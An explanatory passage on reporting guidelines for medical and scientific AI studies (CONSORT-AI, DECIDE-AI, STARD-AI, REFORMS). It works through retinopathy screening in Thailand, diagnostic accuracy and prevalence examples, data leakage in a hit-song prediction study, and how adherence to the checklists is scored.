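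### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

An early live study of this kind took place in Thailand before either guideline existed. It tested a Google deep learning system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

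Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had already tested a deep learning algorithm on 25,326 images of Thai patients from the national screening programme. The country and the patients matched the intended use well. But the study used only gradable images, meaning those clear enough to assess. Because of this exclusion at the level of the input data, the results did not cover patients whose photographs were unreadable.

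Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system. They found that the image quality the system needed conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could produce. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

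Google's engineers had trained the model on high-quality scans and deliberately set it to reject images below a certain standard, to keep its answers accurate. The accuracy figure and the rejection rate are therefore linked, and neither means much alone. If a system rejects 20% of images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer for 72% of all images. A stricter standard might raise the accuracy figure while leaving more patients without an answer.

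Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet caused further delays because the system processed images in the cloud. One nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

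The system also had successes. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. But a hospital that knew only the accuracy figure would not have anticipated the problems, which fall under items in both guidelines.

| What happened in the clinics | CONSORT-AI items | DECIDE-AI items |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejected over a fifth of images | 4a(ii) input criteria; 5(iii) poor-quality inputs | 3a criteria for patients and data; 4b handling of inputs; 9a missing data |
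| Nurses took photographs quickly and in poor light | 5(ii) how staff acquired inputs; 5(iv) users' expertise | 5a setting; 5b workflow |
| Slow connections delayed results | 4b integration at the site | 5a setting; 13a malfunctions |
| Patients had to travel to another clinic | 5(iii) effect on care; 5(vi) use of outputs | 10b changes to workflow; 13b indirect harm |
| Nurses retook or edited rejected images | 5(iv) handling of inputs | 10a departures from intended use; 14a usability |

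Of these, item 5(iii) probably matters most. Under it, a trial report would have included both the share of unusable images and what happened to the patients they came from.

Following the guidelines could not have revealed these problems from laboratory data, though. A laboratory study can report the standard that images must meet, but nobody knows how many photographs from a dim clinic will fail it until nurses take them there. Regulators didn't require a test in clinics. According to MIT Technology Review, the approval standards in the United States and Europe focused mainly on accuracy, and Google already had the European CE mark, which covered Thailand. The checklists help once the fieldwork is done, by making it harder for researchers to publish the accuracy figure and leave out the rejected images.

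*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study of accuracy in live use, which screened 7,940 patients in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who also read each image. The system caught 91.4% of cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%. Each correctly cleared about 95% of patients without the condition.

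This does not prove that Google had fixed the problems in the clinics, because the researchers had finished screening patients by the time Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, publicised the fieldwork that April. The study's abstract also combines referrals for signs of disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images into one figure, 31.5% of patients. A clinic planning for extra referrals would need the number of ungradable images separately, as item 5(iii) of CONSORT-AI would require in a trial.

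Specialists read every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test the system without that backup. It also had no randomised control group. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary, treats the study's findings on feasibility and the delivery of care as more valuable than its accuracy figures. It also lists unanswered questions about the technology's supposed advantages, such as whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they get it on the spot. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning some clinics to the system and others to the usual wait for a specialist, then counting how many patients reached treatment.

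## How STARD-AI ties accuracy to an outcome, a reference standard and a threshold

The 94.7% figure for the software in Thailand measures diagnostic accuracy. In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers compare a test's results with those of the best available method for finding out who has the disease. STARD, the reporting guideline for these studies, first appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it to 30 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended it to AI in September 2025.

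### An accuracy study, step by step

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) evaluates software that checks chest x-rays for seven abnormalities, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung.

The researchers selected 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had had both a chest x-ray and a CT scan. For pneumothorax, which can change quickly, they allowed at most two days between the images. They then ran the software on each x-ray. It reports an abnormality when its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers left at the manufacturer's default of 0.50.

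For the reference standard, radiologists who had not seen the software's results checked the CT scan for a pneumothorax, then judged whether a reader could reasonably have spotted it on the x-ray. Only visible ones counted as cases. Comparing the software's results with these judgements gives four numbers.

| | Visible pneumothorax | No visible pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 19 | 21 |
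| Software negative | 2 | 898 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 19 of 21, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 898 of 919, or 98%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, here only 19 of 40, or 48%, despite the high sensitivity and specificity. With just 21 cases, the sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 97%.

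A program can have high accuracy and still miss many cases, as the one that labels everyone healthy does. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a study of chest x-rays in primary care, reported that the software had an accuracy of 95% but a sensitivity of 48%.

### The STARD-AI items

The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items. Sounderajah and colleagues count 18 as new or modified, which they settled through a consensus process with more than 240 participants. Compared with the 2015 STARD checklist, 14 are new and four are reworded, counting lettered parts separately. The developers kept the older requirements on thresholds, reference standards and disease severity almost word for word, since blood tests raise the same problems as software.

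Under item 3, authors state what the test is for and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. The intended use affects how readers should judge an accuracy figure, as Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*. A test that doctors use to rule a disease out needs very high sensitivity, because nobody will look again at the patients it clears, while a test used to rule a disease in needs very high specificity.

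Under item 15d, authors name the intended user and the expertise that user needs. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) had six doctors read x-rays with and without a different program. The residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3% with the software. The specialists' sensitivity rose from 65.6% to 68.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, though they raised fewer false alarms.

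**Dataset sources and partitioning.** Under STARD-AI, authors state whether the data were collected for the study or taken from routine care or an open repository (item 11). They also describe how developers trained, tuned and tested the model, with the number of cases at each stage (item 15b), and compare the characteristics of the training, tuning and test sets (item 25). For example, *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues, 2024) reports a split of 700,555 public x-rays into 85% for training, 10% for tuning and 5% for testing. Researchers who test a commercial product may know much less. Basar and colleagues took their description of the training data, more than 300,000 x-rays, from the manufacturer's user manual.

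Item 12 of STARD-AI covers who labelled the data, how experienced they were, and whether they did so during care or afterwards. Item 16 covers the reference standard and the reason for choosing it. Under item 17b, authors state whether the people applying the standard knew the test's result, because a radiologist who has seen the software's answer may lean towards it and make the software look more accurate. Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms*, found that 37% of the lung cancer studies they reviewed did not fully report how they established the truth.

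Patients in one study may also get different reference standards. Doctors might biopsy everyone with a suspicious scan but only follow up the rest. Follow-up could miss a slow-growing cancer, and the negative scan would then be counted as correct. The participant flow diagram in item 24 helps readers see who got which standard. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that in up to 26% of diagnostic studies, some participants never got the reference standard.

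Under item 15c, authors report the threshold for a positive result, why they chose it, and whether they fixed it before seeing the data. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* shows how much accuracy depends on the threshold. The software gave each possible pneumothorax a confidence score. When scores of 6 or more counted as positive, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 95%. When only scores of 10 counted, sensitivity fell to 30% and specificity rose to 99%. An advertisement could quote 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and both figures would come from the study, although no single threshold gave both.

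Researchers who try many thresholds and report the best one tend to overstate accuracy, especially in a small study, because that threshold partly fits chance features of the sample. Basar and colleagues avoided this by keeping the software's default threshold. But they had only its yes-or-no answers, so they could not say how accurate it would be for a hospital that used a different threshold.

STARD-AI is weaker than TRIPOD+AI on subgroup performance. TRIPOD+AI's item 23a covers results for key subgroups. STARD-AI's item 21 covers "any analyses" of how accuracy varies, and its item 23 covers error analysis and fairness assessments only if the researchers did them, so a team that never looked for differences between groups can satisfy both. Relevant subgroups may also be anatomical or technical. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, sensitivity was 69.5% in the upper part of the lung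 and 37.5% in the lower part.

Researchers following STARD-AI state whether the mix of disease in their data matches what they would expect in the target population (item 28). For an external evaluation, they also describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data (item 29). Basar and colleagues acknowledge that all their patients had needed a CT scan and were probably sicker than most people who have a chest x-ray. They warn readers not to apply their predictive values to routine x-rays.

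The checklist is long, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* criticises it for lacking detailed instructions for authors. For the older items, authors can use the worked examples that Cohen and colleagues wrote for STARD 2015.

### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease. Suppose a specialist clinic and a screening programme each give 10,000 people a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the clinic, 20% of those tested have the disease, and in the screening programme, 1% do.

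| | Clinic, 20% prevalence | Screening, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| People without it | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| True positives | 1,800 | 90 |
| False positives | 800 | 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 8% |

The test is wrong about one healthy person in ten in both places. In the screening programme, healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so false alarms swamp the correct ones. In general:

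positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The test is therefore 90% accurate in both places, but a doctor who tells a screened patient that a positive result is 90% likely to be right is badly wrong.

Negative results can mislead in the opposite direction. In the screening example, 99.9% of negative results are correct, but 99% of the people screened were healthy to begin with, and the test missed one case in ten. The 99.9% figure therefore doesn't prove that the test can safely rule out disease.

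A comparison of seven commercial devices for detecting lung cancer shows the problem on real patients. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that the devices were tested on x-rays from 5,235 consecutive adults, of whom 1.4%, or about 73 people, had lung cancer with a visible tumour. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* reports that the devices produced between 10 and 2,039 more false positives than radiologists did. Even if the device with the most false positives had detected every one of those cancers, fewer than 4% of its positive results would have been correct.

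### Spectrum effects

The screening calculation uses 90% for sensitivity and specificity in both the clinic and the general population. In practice these figures often change between the two settings, because people in the general population, with or without the disease, are healthier than their counterparts in the clinic. Researchers call this the spectrum effect.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy can vary between groups of patients. Many diseases lie on a continuum, such as blood sugar in diabetes, and doctors set a threshold for diagnosis. Every test has some error, which is most likely to misclassify people whose true values are close to the threshold. A group with many mild cases has more people just above the threshold, so the test misses a larger share of cases.

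In the pneumothorax study by Nakamura and colleagues, the software caught 97.4% of large pneumothoraces, which often need a chest tube, but 44.9% of small ones. Its sensitivity would be about 87% at a hospital where 80% of cases were large, and about 55% where 20% were. Its overall sensitivity of 61.0% reflects the mix of emergency and intensive care patients at one Tokyo hospital.

Whom researchers recruit can have the same effect. In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) modelled a cheap swab test for tuberculosis using data from accuracy studies and a population survey. They estimated that it would detect 68% of cases among people who seek care for symptoms, 55% among people who report a cough when screened, and 33% in the general population. The swab detects bacteria in the airways, and people with more bacteria tend to have more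 symptoms. The researchers argue that the level of disease a test can detect is stable, while its sensitivity depends on how many patients exceed that level. Under items 26a and 26b of STARD-AI, authors report how severe the disease was in participants who had it and what other conditions the rest had, so readers can compare the participants with their own patients.

A test looks especially accurate when a study compares obvious cases with healthy volunteers. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. In one, the infected patients came from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and the others from an orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial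 infection, 78% of positive results will be right based on the first study, but only 50% based on the second. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of participants.

The spectrum effect can also make a prevalence calculation too pessimistic. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that accuracy varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. If that pattern held from 20% prevalence down to 1%, specificity in the screening example would rise from 90% to between about 92% and 99.5%, and the 990 false positives would fall to between about 800 and 50. Sensitivity would probably fall too. The range of false positives is so wide that only a study in the screened population could establish the actual number.

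### Agreement, diagnosis and benefit

As with the sepsis models, the result also depends on what counts as a case. In the tuberculosis model, the swab's sensitivity among people seeking care was 68% when the reference standard was growing the bacteria in a laboratory. For the same swab and patients, it was 80% when the standard was Xpert, a rapid molecular test that itself misses people with few bacteria.

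Changing the reference standard for chest x-ray software can change the claim being made as well as the measured accuracy. One patient in the study by Basar and colleagues was a 69-year-old woman who had an x-ray at a routine check-up. The software marked a nodule, a CT scan confirmed it, and a biopsy showed lung cancer. Claims that software matches what radiologists see, finds what a biopsy would confirm as cancer, or helps patients live longer each need their own evidence.

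Many studies test only agreement with radiologists. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, for example, used radiologists' written reports as its reference standard, and the researchers extracted the findings from them with the help of a language model. If a radiologist missed a nodule and the software found it, that would count as a false positive. STARD-AI does not prevent such a study from having "diagnostic accuracy" in its title. Under item 1, authors identify the work as an accuracy study and give a measure of accuracy, but the title need not name the reference standard.

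Hofmeister and colleagues tested how well a model trained to agree with radiologists could diagnose pneumonia. They trained it on x-rays with labels from radiologists' routine reports, and it reached an AUC of 0.985 on held-back images from the same collections. They then tested it on two groups of hospital patients with suspected pneumonia, 430 in total, whom an expert panel had diagnosed using scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. The AUC fell to about 0.74 in both groups. Senior radiologists reading the same x-rays did no better overall, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78. The model had apparently learned to read x-rays much as radiologists do, including making the same mistakes.

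Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated AI's performance because they used an unreliable reference standard. That is probably part of the explanation, but the patients also differed. Everyone in the new groups had suspected pneumonia, and the median age in one group was 84, so it was harder to tell who had it. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to score the model on the same patients against both standards.

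A biopsy is closer to the truth about cancer, but doctors do not take one from people with clear x-rays, so researchers combine it with other evidence. The comparison of seven lung cancer devices used diagnosis by a team of specialists as its reference standard, which supports a claim about cancer. Basar and colleagues used nodules or masses on CT, and many nodules are harmless. The 77% sensitivity they reported for nodules and masses therefore does not establish how many cancers the software would find.

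A correct cancer diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment or spares them something worse. Basar and colleagues state that their study cannot establish equivalence to radiologists, faster work or any effect on patients' outcomes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), by the Scottish Health Technologies Group, found limited or no published evidence on clinical effectiveness, safety or patients' experience. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, lists in its *Approach to evidence generation* what hospitals could measure besides accuracy, including the time from x-ray to CT report, the number of cancers found and how advanced they were.

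## How REFORMS applies the same discipline outside medicine

The four clinical guidelines concern tools that someone might use on patients. In other fields, researchers often train a model that nobody intends to use. Sociologists, for example, have trained models on years of family surveys to find out how predictable children's lives are, and the accuracy of the predictions is the finding. In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) use the term "machine-learning-based science" for research like this, which uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They found that many fields have adopted machine learning without a fixed standard for reporting it, so the same mistakes recur across disciplines.

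The *REFORMS* guideline (2024) covers two kinds of mistake. Its launch post, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, describes them as errors of interpretation, such as overstating where a model works, and errors of execution, which researchers make while running the analysis. The clinical items on scope mostly guard against overstatement, but an error of execution can make a claim false even for the cases the researchers tested.

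### How 19 researchers agreed on 32 questions

According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* website, the project's 19 authors work in computer science, mathematics, social science and health research. They came together after a workshop on reproducibility problems in machine-learning-based science, where most had been speakers or organisers. They started with the steps of a typical machine learning project and borrowed from three checklists: the 2015 version of TRIPOD, one for AI in medical imaging, and one for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. After an online meeting, they edited the list together and removed questions that would apply to only a few studies.

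| Module | Questions | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Study goals | 3 | The population the claim is about, and why they used machine learning |
| 2 Computational reproducibility | 5 | Data, code, computing equipment and instructions for rerunning the analysis |
| 3 Data quality | 7 | Sources, sampling, outcome, sample size and missing data |
| 4 Data preprocessing | 3 | Exclusions, corrupt records and changes to the raw data |
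| 5 Modelling | 6 | How they built, chose and tested models, and what they compared them with |
| 6 Data leakage | 3 | Why the test was independent of the training |
| 7 Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Performance measures, margins of error and statistical tests |
| 8 Generalizability and limitations | 2 | Where the findings should and should not hold |

The REFORMS process was lighter than CONSORT-AI's. Kapoor and colleagues describe no outside survey or formal vote, and people who attend a workshop on a reproducibility crisis probably already believe the crisis exists. However, they reviewed documented failures for each module. In one study they cite, researchers had promised in 1,792 papers to share their data on request, but for 93% of those papers they did not.

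Such figures show that a problem is common, but not that a checklist would fix it. The best evidence that a checklist can help comes from NeurIPS. Around half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019, the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Other changes between the two years may explain part of the increase.

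### The questions that bound a claim

The *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists the "population or distribution about which the scientific claim is made" as item 1a. It includes "distribution" because the claim may be about emails, songs or counties instead of people. One example in the guidance is "people engaging in online debates on climate change". Researchers may choose a population because they have data on it, so a team with records for every US county can make its claim about US counties. This concession is sensible because it encourages researchers to fit the claim to the data.

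Item 3b is the sampling frame, the "distribution or set from which the dataset is sampled". Under item 3g, authors justify why this source "is representative of the one about which the scientific claim is being made". Suppose researchers make a claim about US voters but collect posts from one social network. They would answer 1a with US voters and 3b with the network's users, and in 3g they would have to explain why those users are representative of US voters.

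Like item 5a of TRIPOD+AI, item 3g does not specify how to measure representativeness. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an unrepresentative sample can be good enough for comparisons within it. They warn that collecting more data from an unrepresentative source narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias, which makes a wrong answer look more certain.

Item 3d covers the "definition of the outcome variable of the model along with descriptive statistics, if applicable". Researchers often measure a stand-in for something they cannot observe directly, called a construct, as when they use school grades to measure academic performance. The claim then depends heavily on how good the stand-in is, and benchmark scores for language models raise the same problem. But the item doesn't mention constructs, and Kapoor and colleagues discuss them only in their longer explanation, where they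 advise authors to note any mismatch between the construct and the measure. Someone who read only the template could define the grades precisely and still present the results as being about academic performance.

Item 8a is "evidence of external validity". Authors can test their claim on data from elsewhere or argue from earlier research that it should hold there. What has to hold elsewhere depends on the claim, as three of Kapoor and colleagues' examples show:

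- One team found that the median active sender of US campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them. This is a claim about a pattern, and it may not hold in other elections.
- Another team built a model to forecast a city's flu cases. Its claim depends on whether that same model keeps working in later years.
- A third team tested an algorithm that assigns refugees to places to live, and estimated that it would raise their employment by roughly 40% to 70%. The claim was that this way of assigning people works, not that governments could use the trained model as it stood.

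The 2026 studies of the second Epic Sepsis Model resemble the refugee study more than the flu study, because they tested a model plus a procedure for adapting it to local patients.

Item 8b covers "contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold". This is more specific than a general item on limitations because authors have to name contexts where the claim would fail. Kapoor and colleagues argue that authors are in the best position to know these limits. But authors also have the most to lose by stating them, and they could satisfy the item by naming a context where no reader would have considered applying the findings.

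### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information about the test cases, or about the answer, that it would not have when making real predictions. The three items in module 6 cover the main ways this happens.

Under item 6a, authors justify that their processing and modelling steps "only use information from the training dataset". A common mistake is to process the data before splitting it. For example, if researchers fill in missing values with an average from the whole dataset, the training records contain information from the test records.

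Item 6b covers duplicates and related cases. Suppose researchers have two scans from each of 500 patients and randomly put half of the 1,000 scans in the test set. About half of the test scans will come from patients whose other scan is in the training set. A model that has only learned to recognise individual patients will get those right and guess on the rest. With two equally common diagnoses, it would score about 75% on the test set but 50% on new patients from the same hospital.

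Under item 6c, authors explain why each input is "legitimate for the task at hand". Kapoor and colleagues cite a prominent study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They also cite the first Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotics as an input.

Leakage is therefore a different problem from poor transportability. If a model is 90% accurate at one hospital and fails at others, its developers can correct their claim by limiting it to that hospital. Limiting the claim does not help if the model scored 90% because some patients were in both the training and test data, since the figure is then wrong for new patients at that hospital too.

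### The hit-song study

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023) came from researchers at Claremont Graduate University and Immersion Neuroscience, the company whose software they used. They had 33 people listen to 24 recent songs while wearing heart sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and classed 13 as hits, each with over 700,000 streams, and 11 as flops. The software turned the heart data into a measure of attention and emotion called immersion, which the researchers averaged across listeners, leaving 24 cases, one per song. A simple statistical model using two measures identified hits with 69% accuracy.

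Since 24 cases are too few for machine learning, the researchers generated 10,000 synthetic cases with the same statistical patterns. They trained a more complex model on half of these and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97.2% of the time.

The mistake was to split the data after generating the synthetic cases. There were more than 400 synthetic cases for every real song, so the training and test halves both came from the same 24 songs. The final model also relied almost entirely on a method that classifies each case by finding the most similar training cases, so it probably had close matches for nearly every test case.

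The researchers then tried the model on the 24 real songs, and it classified 23 correctly. They had generated the training data from those same songs, so this was not an independent check. Researchers at Princeton University corrected the error using the original data and found that the accuracy was little better than random. They also showed that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the synthetic data.

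The study's results for the first minute of each song also suggest that the gain from machine learning was not real. The complex model classified 74% of the synthetic cases correctly but only 66% of the real songs, the same as the simple model. The 82% reported in the abstract was the complex model's accuracy on synthetic hits alone.

Limiting the 97% claim to one streaming service or to listeners in California would not have made it true, because the authors never tested the model on a song that had played no part in its training. Item 6a addresses this mistake. According to the paper, the authors generated the data before splitting it, so a referee who checked the order of the steps could have caught the error. The Princeton researchers also found that the authors had not included their analysis code, an omission that Item 2b would have exposed.

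Even if the 97% figure had been right, it would have needed careful wording because the study's songs were not typical of new songs. More than half of them were hits, but the paper cites research that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits. The researchers reported that the model correctly classified 96.6% of hits and 97.6% of flops. If those rates were right and 4% of songs were hits, only about 63% of the songs the model predicted to be hits would actually be hits. Authors answering item 3g would have had to address the difference between the study's share of hits and the share among new songs.

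The researchers acknowledged near the end of the paper that they had no outside sample of songs and that the model "might have overfitted the data". The publisher's news item, *Machine learning helps researchers identify hit songs with 97% accuracy* (Pirchner, 2023), called the accuracy "close-to-perfect". Scientific American also reported the 97% figure, but noted that other scientists in the field were not ready to call the work a success.

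### The survey of leakage across fields

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write REFORMS, keep a running list of reviews that have found leakage in published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) reports 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), gives 294 papers in 17 fields. The latest count is 648 papers in 30 fields, from their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024.

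The total depends heavily on where reviewers have looked. One review of legal research found leakage in 156 of 171 papers, which is almost a quarter of the 648 affected papers. Most of the fields on the list are medical. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* attributes this to medical researchers checking each other's work more carefully, and suggests that the full number is far higher. The list cannot show what share of all machine learning papers have leakage, because reviewers may choose areas where they already suspect it.

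Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. They found leakage in 4 of 12 papers, and all four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. This seriously limits any reporting guideline, because researchers who don't know they have made a mistake will sincerely report that they haven't. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that having to justify each step makes such errors easier to detect, but that others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. The five questions on reproducibility therefore matter as much for catching leakage as the three on leakage.

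### Starting from a claim or from a use

All four clinical guidelines have an item on intended use, and the items on users, sites and workflow follow from it. REFORMS has no such item. Its first question is about the population in the scientific claim, and researchers could answer all 32 questions without stating who would act on a prediction.

For much of science, this is the right place to start. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) used survey data from a child's birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as household income and suspension from school, and found that most were not very predictable. Nobody is meant to use these models, so an item on intended users would have no useful answer.

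The starting point also affects what counts as an overclaim. A company overclaims if its software works less well for customers than advertised, whereas Cantrell and colleagues would overclaim if the outcomes were predictable and their models were poor. To guard against this, they trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and checked that their results were similar to the best entries in an earlier prediction contest that used the same survey. A hospital buying a sepsis model has less need to know how thousands of other models would have performed.

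Some papers make both kinds of claim. The hit-song researchers proposed that streaming services could use wearable sensors to build playlists. To assess that proposal, a reader would need to know whether listeners would wear the sensors and like the playlists. REFORMS has no items on either question.

Kapoor and colleagues left out commercial prediction, such as forecasting which advertisements people will click on. They argue that a company soon sees whether its predictions come true, and that this is a better test than a checklist. Their argument is reasonable for advertisements but less so for sepsis, since the Michigan study of Epic's first model came out three years after the model's release.

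### Uptake since publication

REFORMS lacks the network of medical journals and guideline developers that supports the clinical checklists. It is listed in the EQUATOR library (EQUATOR Network, *REFORMS*, 2024), but a political scientist is unlikely to look there. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that journals could require a completed checklist, but there is little sign that journals do. Some journals and fields have their own checklists, including Nature's *Machine Learning Checklist* and, for neural engineering, *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* by Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025). *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for using language models in health economics, lists REFORMS among the existing guidelines its developers reviewed.

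Nobody appears to have published a study of adherence to REFORMS, though many such studies exist for medicine's reporting guidelines. In the clearest recent example of its use, Cantrell and colleagues included a completed REFORMS checklist as an appendix to their study in October 2026. Two of the four authors, Emily Cantrell and Matthew Salganik, also helped write REFORMS, so this is weak evidence that other researchers are adopting it.

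The study does make a carefully bounded claim. Its title specifies that the models were trained on one survey dataset, and the authors treat the 484 outcomes as a complete set from that survey, not as a sample of everything that might happen to a person. To avoid inflated results, they chose the best model for each outcome on one part of the data and measured its performance on another. They have also used only half of the families so far, and plan to run the final procedure once on the other half after reviewers and editors have commented.

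## What compliance studies have found

Researchers measure compliance with a reporting guideline as the share of applicable checklist items that a published report satisfies, which they call adherence or concordance. The results for medical AI vary widely. In a review of 152 machine learning prediction studies from 2018 and 2019, the median paper satisfied 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. In a review of 65 trials of AI systems published after CONSORT-AI, the median was 90%. Trial reports may well be more complete because journals have promoted CONSORT since the 1990s, but part of the gap could come from how the reviewers counted.

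### How reviewers calculate a score

A reviewer reads each paper and marks every item as reported, not reported or not applicable. The score is the number of reported items divided by the number of applicable ones. Most items cover several pieces of information, so reviewers have to decide how to mark an item when a paper includes only some of them.

Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, use the item on titles to illustrate the usual scoring rule for TRIPOD. A complete title makes clear that the study developed or validated a model, that the model makes predictions, whom it is for and what outcome it predicts. A title with only three of these four elements gets no credit. Among the 152 machine learning studies, 91% of titles named the outcome, but only 5% were complete.

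A hypothetical paper shows how much the rules matter. Suppose five of the 20 items on a checklist do not apply to the paper. Of the other 15, it reports six fully and five partly, and omits four.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Only full reporting counts | 6 ÷ 15 | 40% |
| Partial reporting earns half a point | 8.5 ÷ 15 | 57% |
| Partial reporting counts as full | 11 ÷ 15 | 73% |
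| Only full reporting counts, and inapplicable items count as reported | 11 ÷ 20 | 55% |
| Only full reporting counts, and inapplicable items count as missing | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |

Measured adherence depends on how items are scored. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) scored 178 published trial protocols on ten items. Average adherence was about 46% when they counted an item only if all its parts were reported, and about 69% when they counted each part separately.

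Reporting checklists often include items that do not apply to a given AI study. Siddiqui, Shahzad and Ayub, in *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Clinical Trials in Artificial Intelligence*, scored 15 trials from 2015 to 2020 and found that five CONSORT-AI items did not apply to most of them. By contrast, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, answered yes or no for every item in every trial, which could lower a trial's score when an item did not apply to it.

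Some reviewers also read the items more generously than others. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer* gives all 22 of its studies credit for their titles and 82% credit for their abstracts, while none of the 152 machine learning studies had a complete abstract. A difference this large suggests different standards of marking, although authors in one specialty might also write better titles and abstracts. The reviewers of the 65 trials openly relaxed the requirement to name the type of AI model in the title or abstract, because they doubted that a short description would tell readers much.

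Reviewers also differ in whether they read the whole paper or only the abstract, and in which model they score when a paper has several. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, does not combine two adherence results because one came from abstracts scored on four items and the other from full papers scored on 22.

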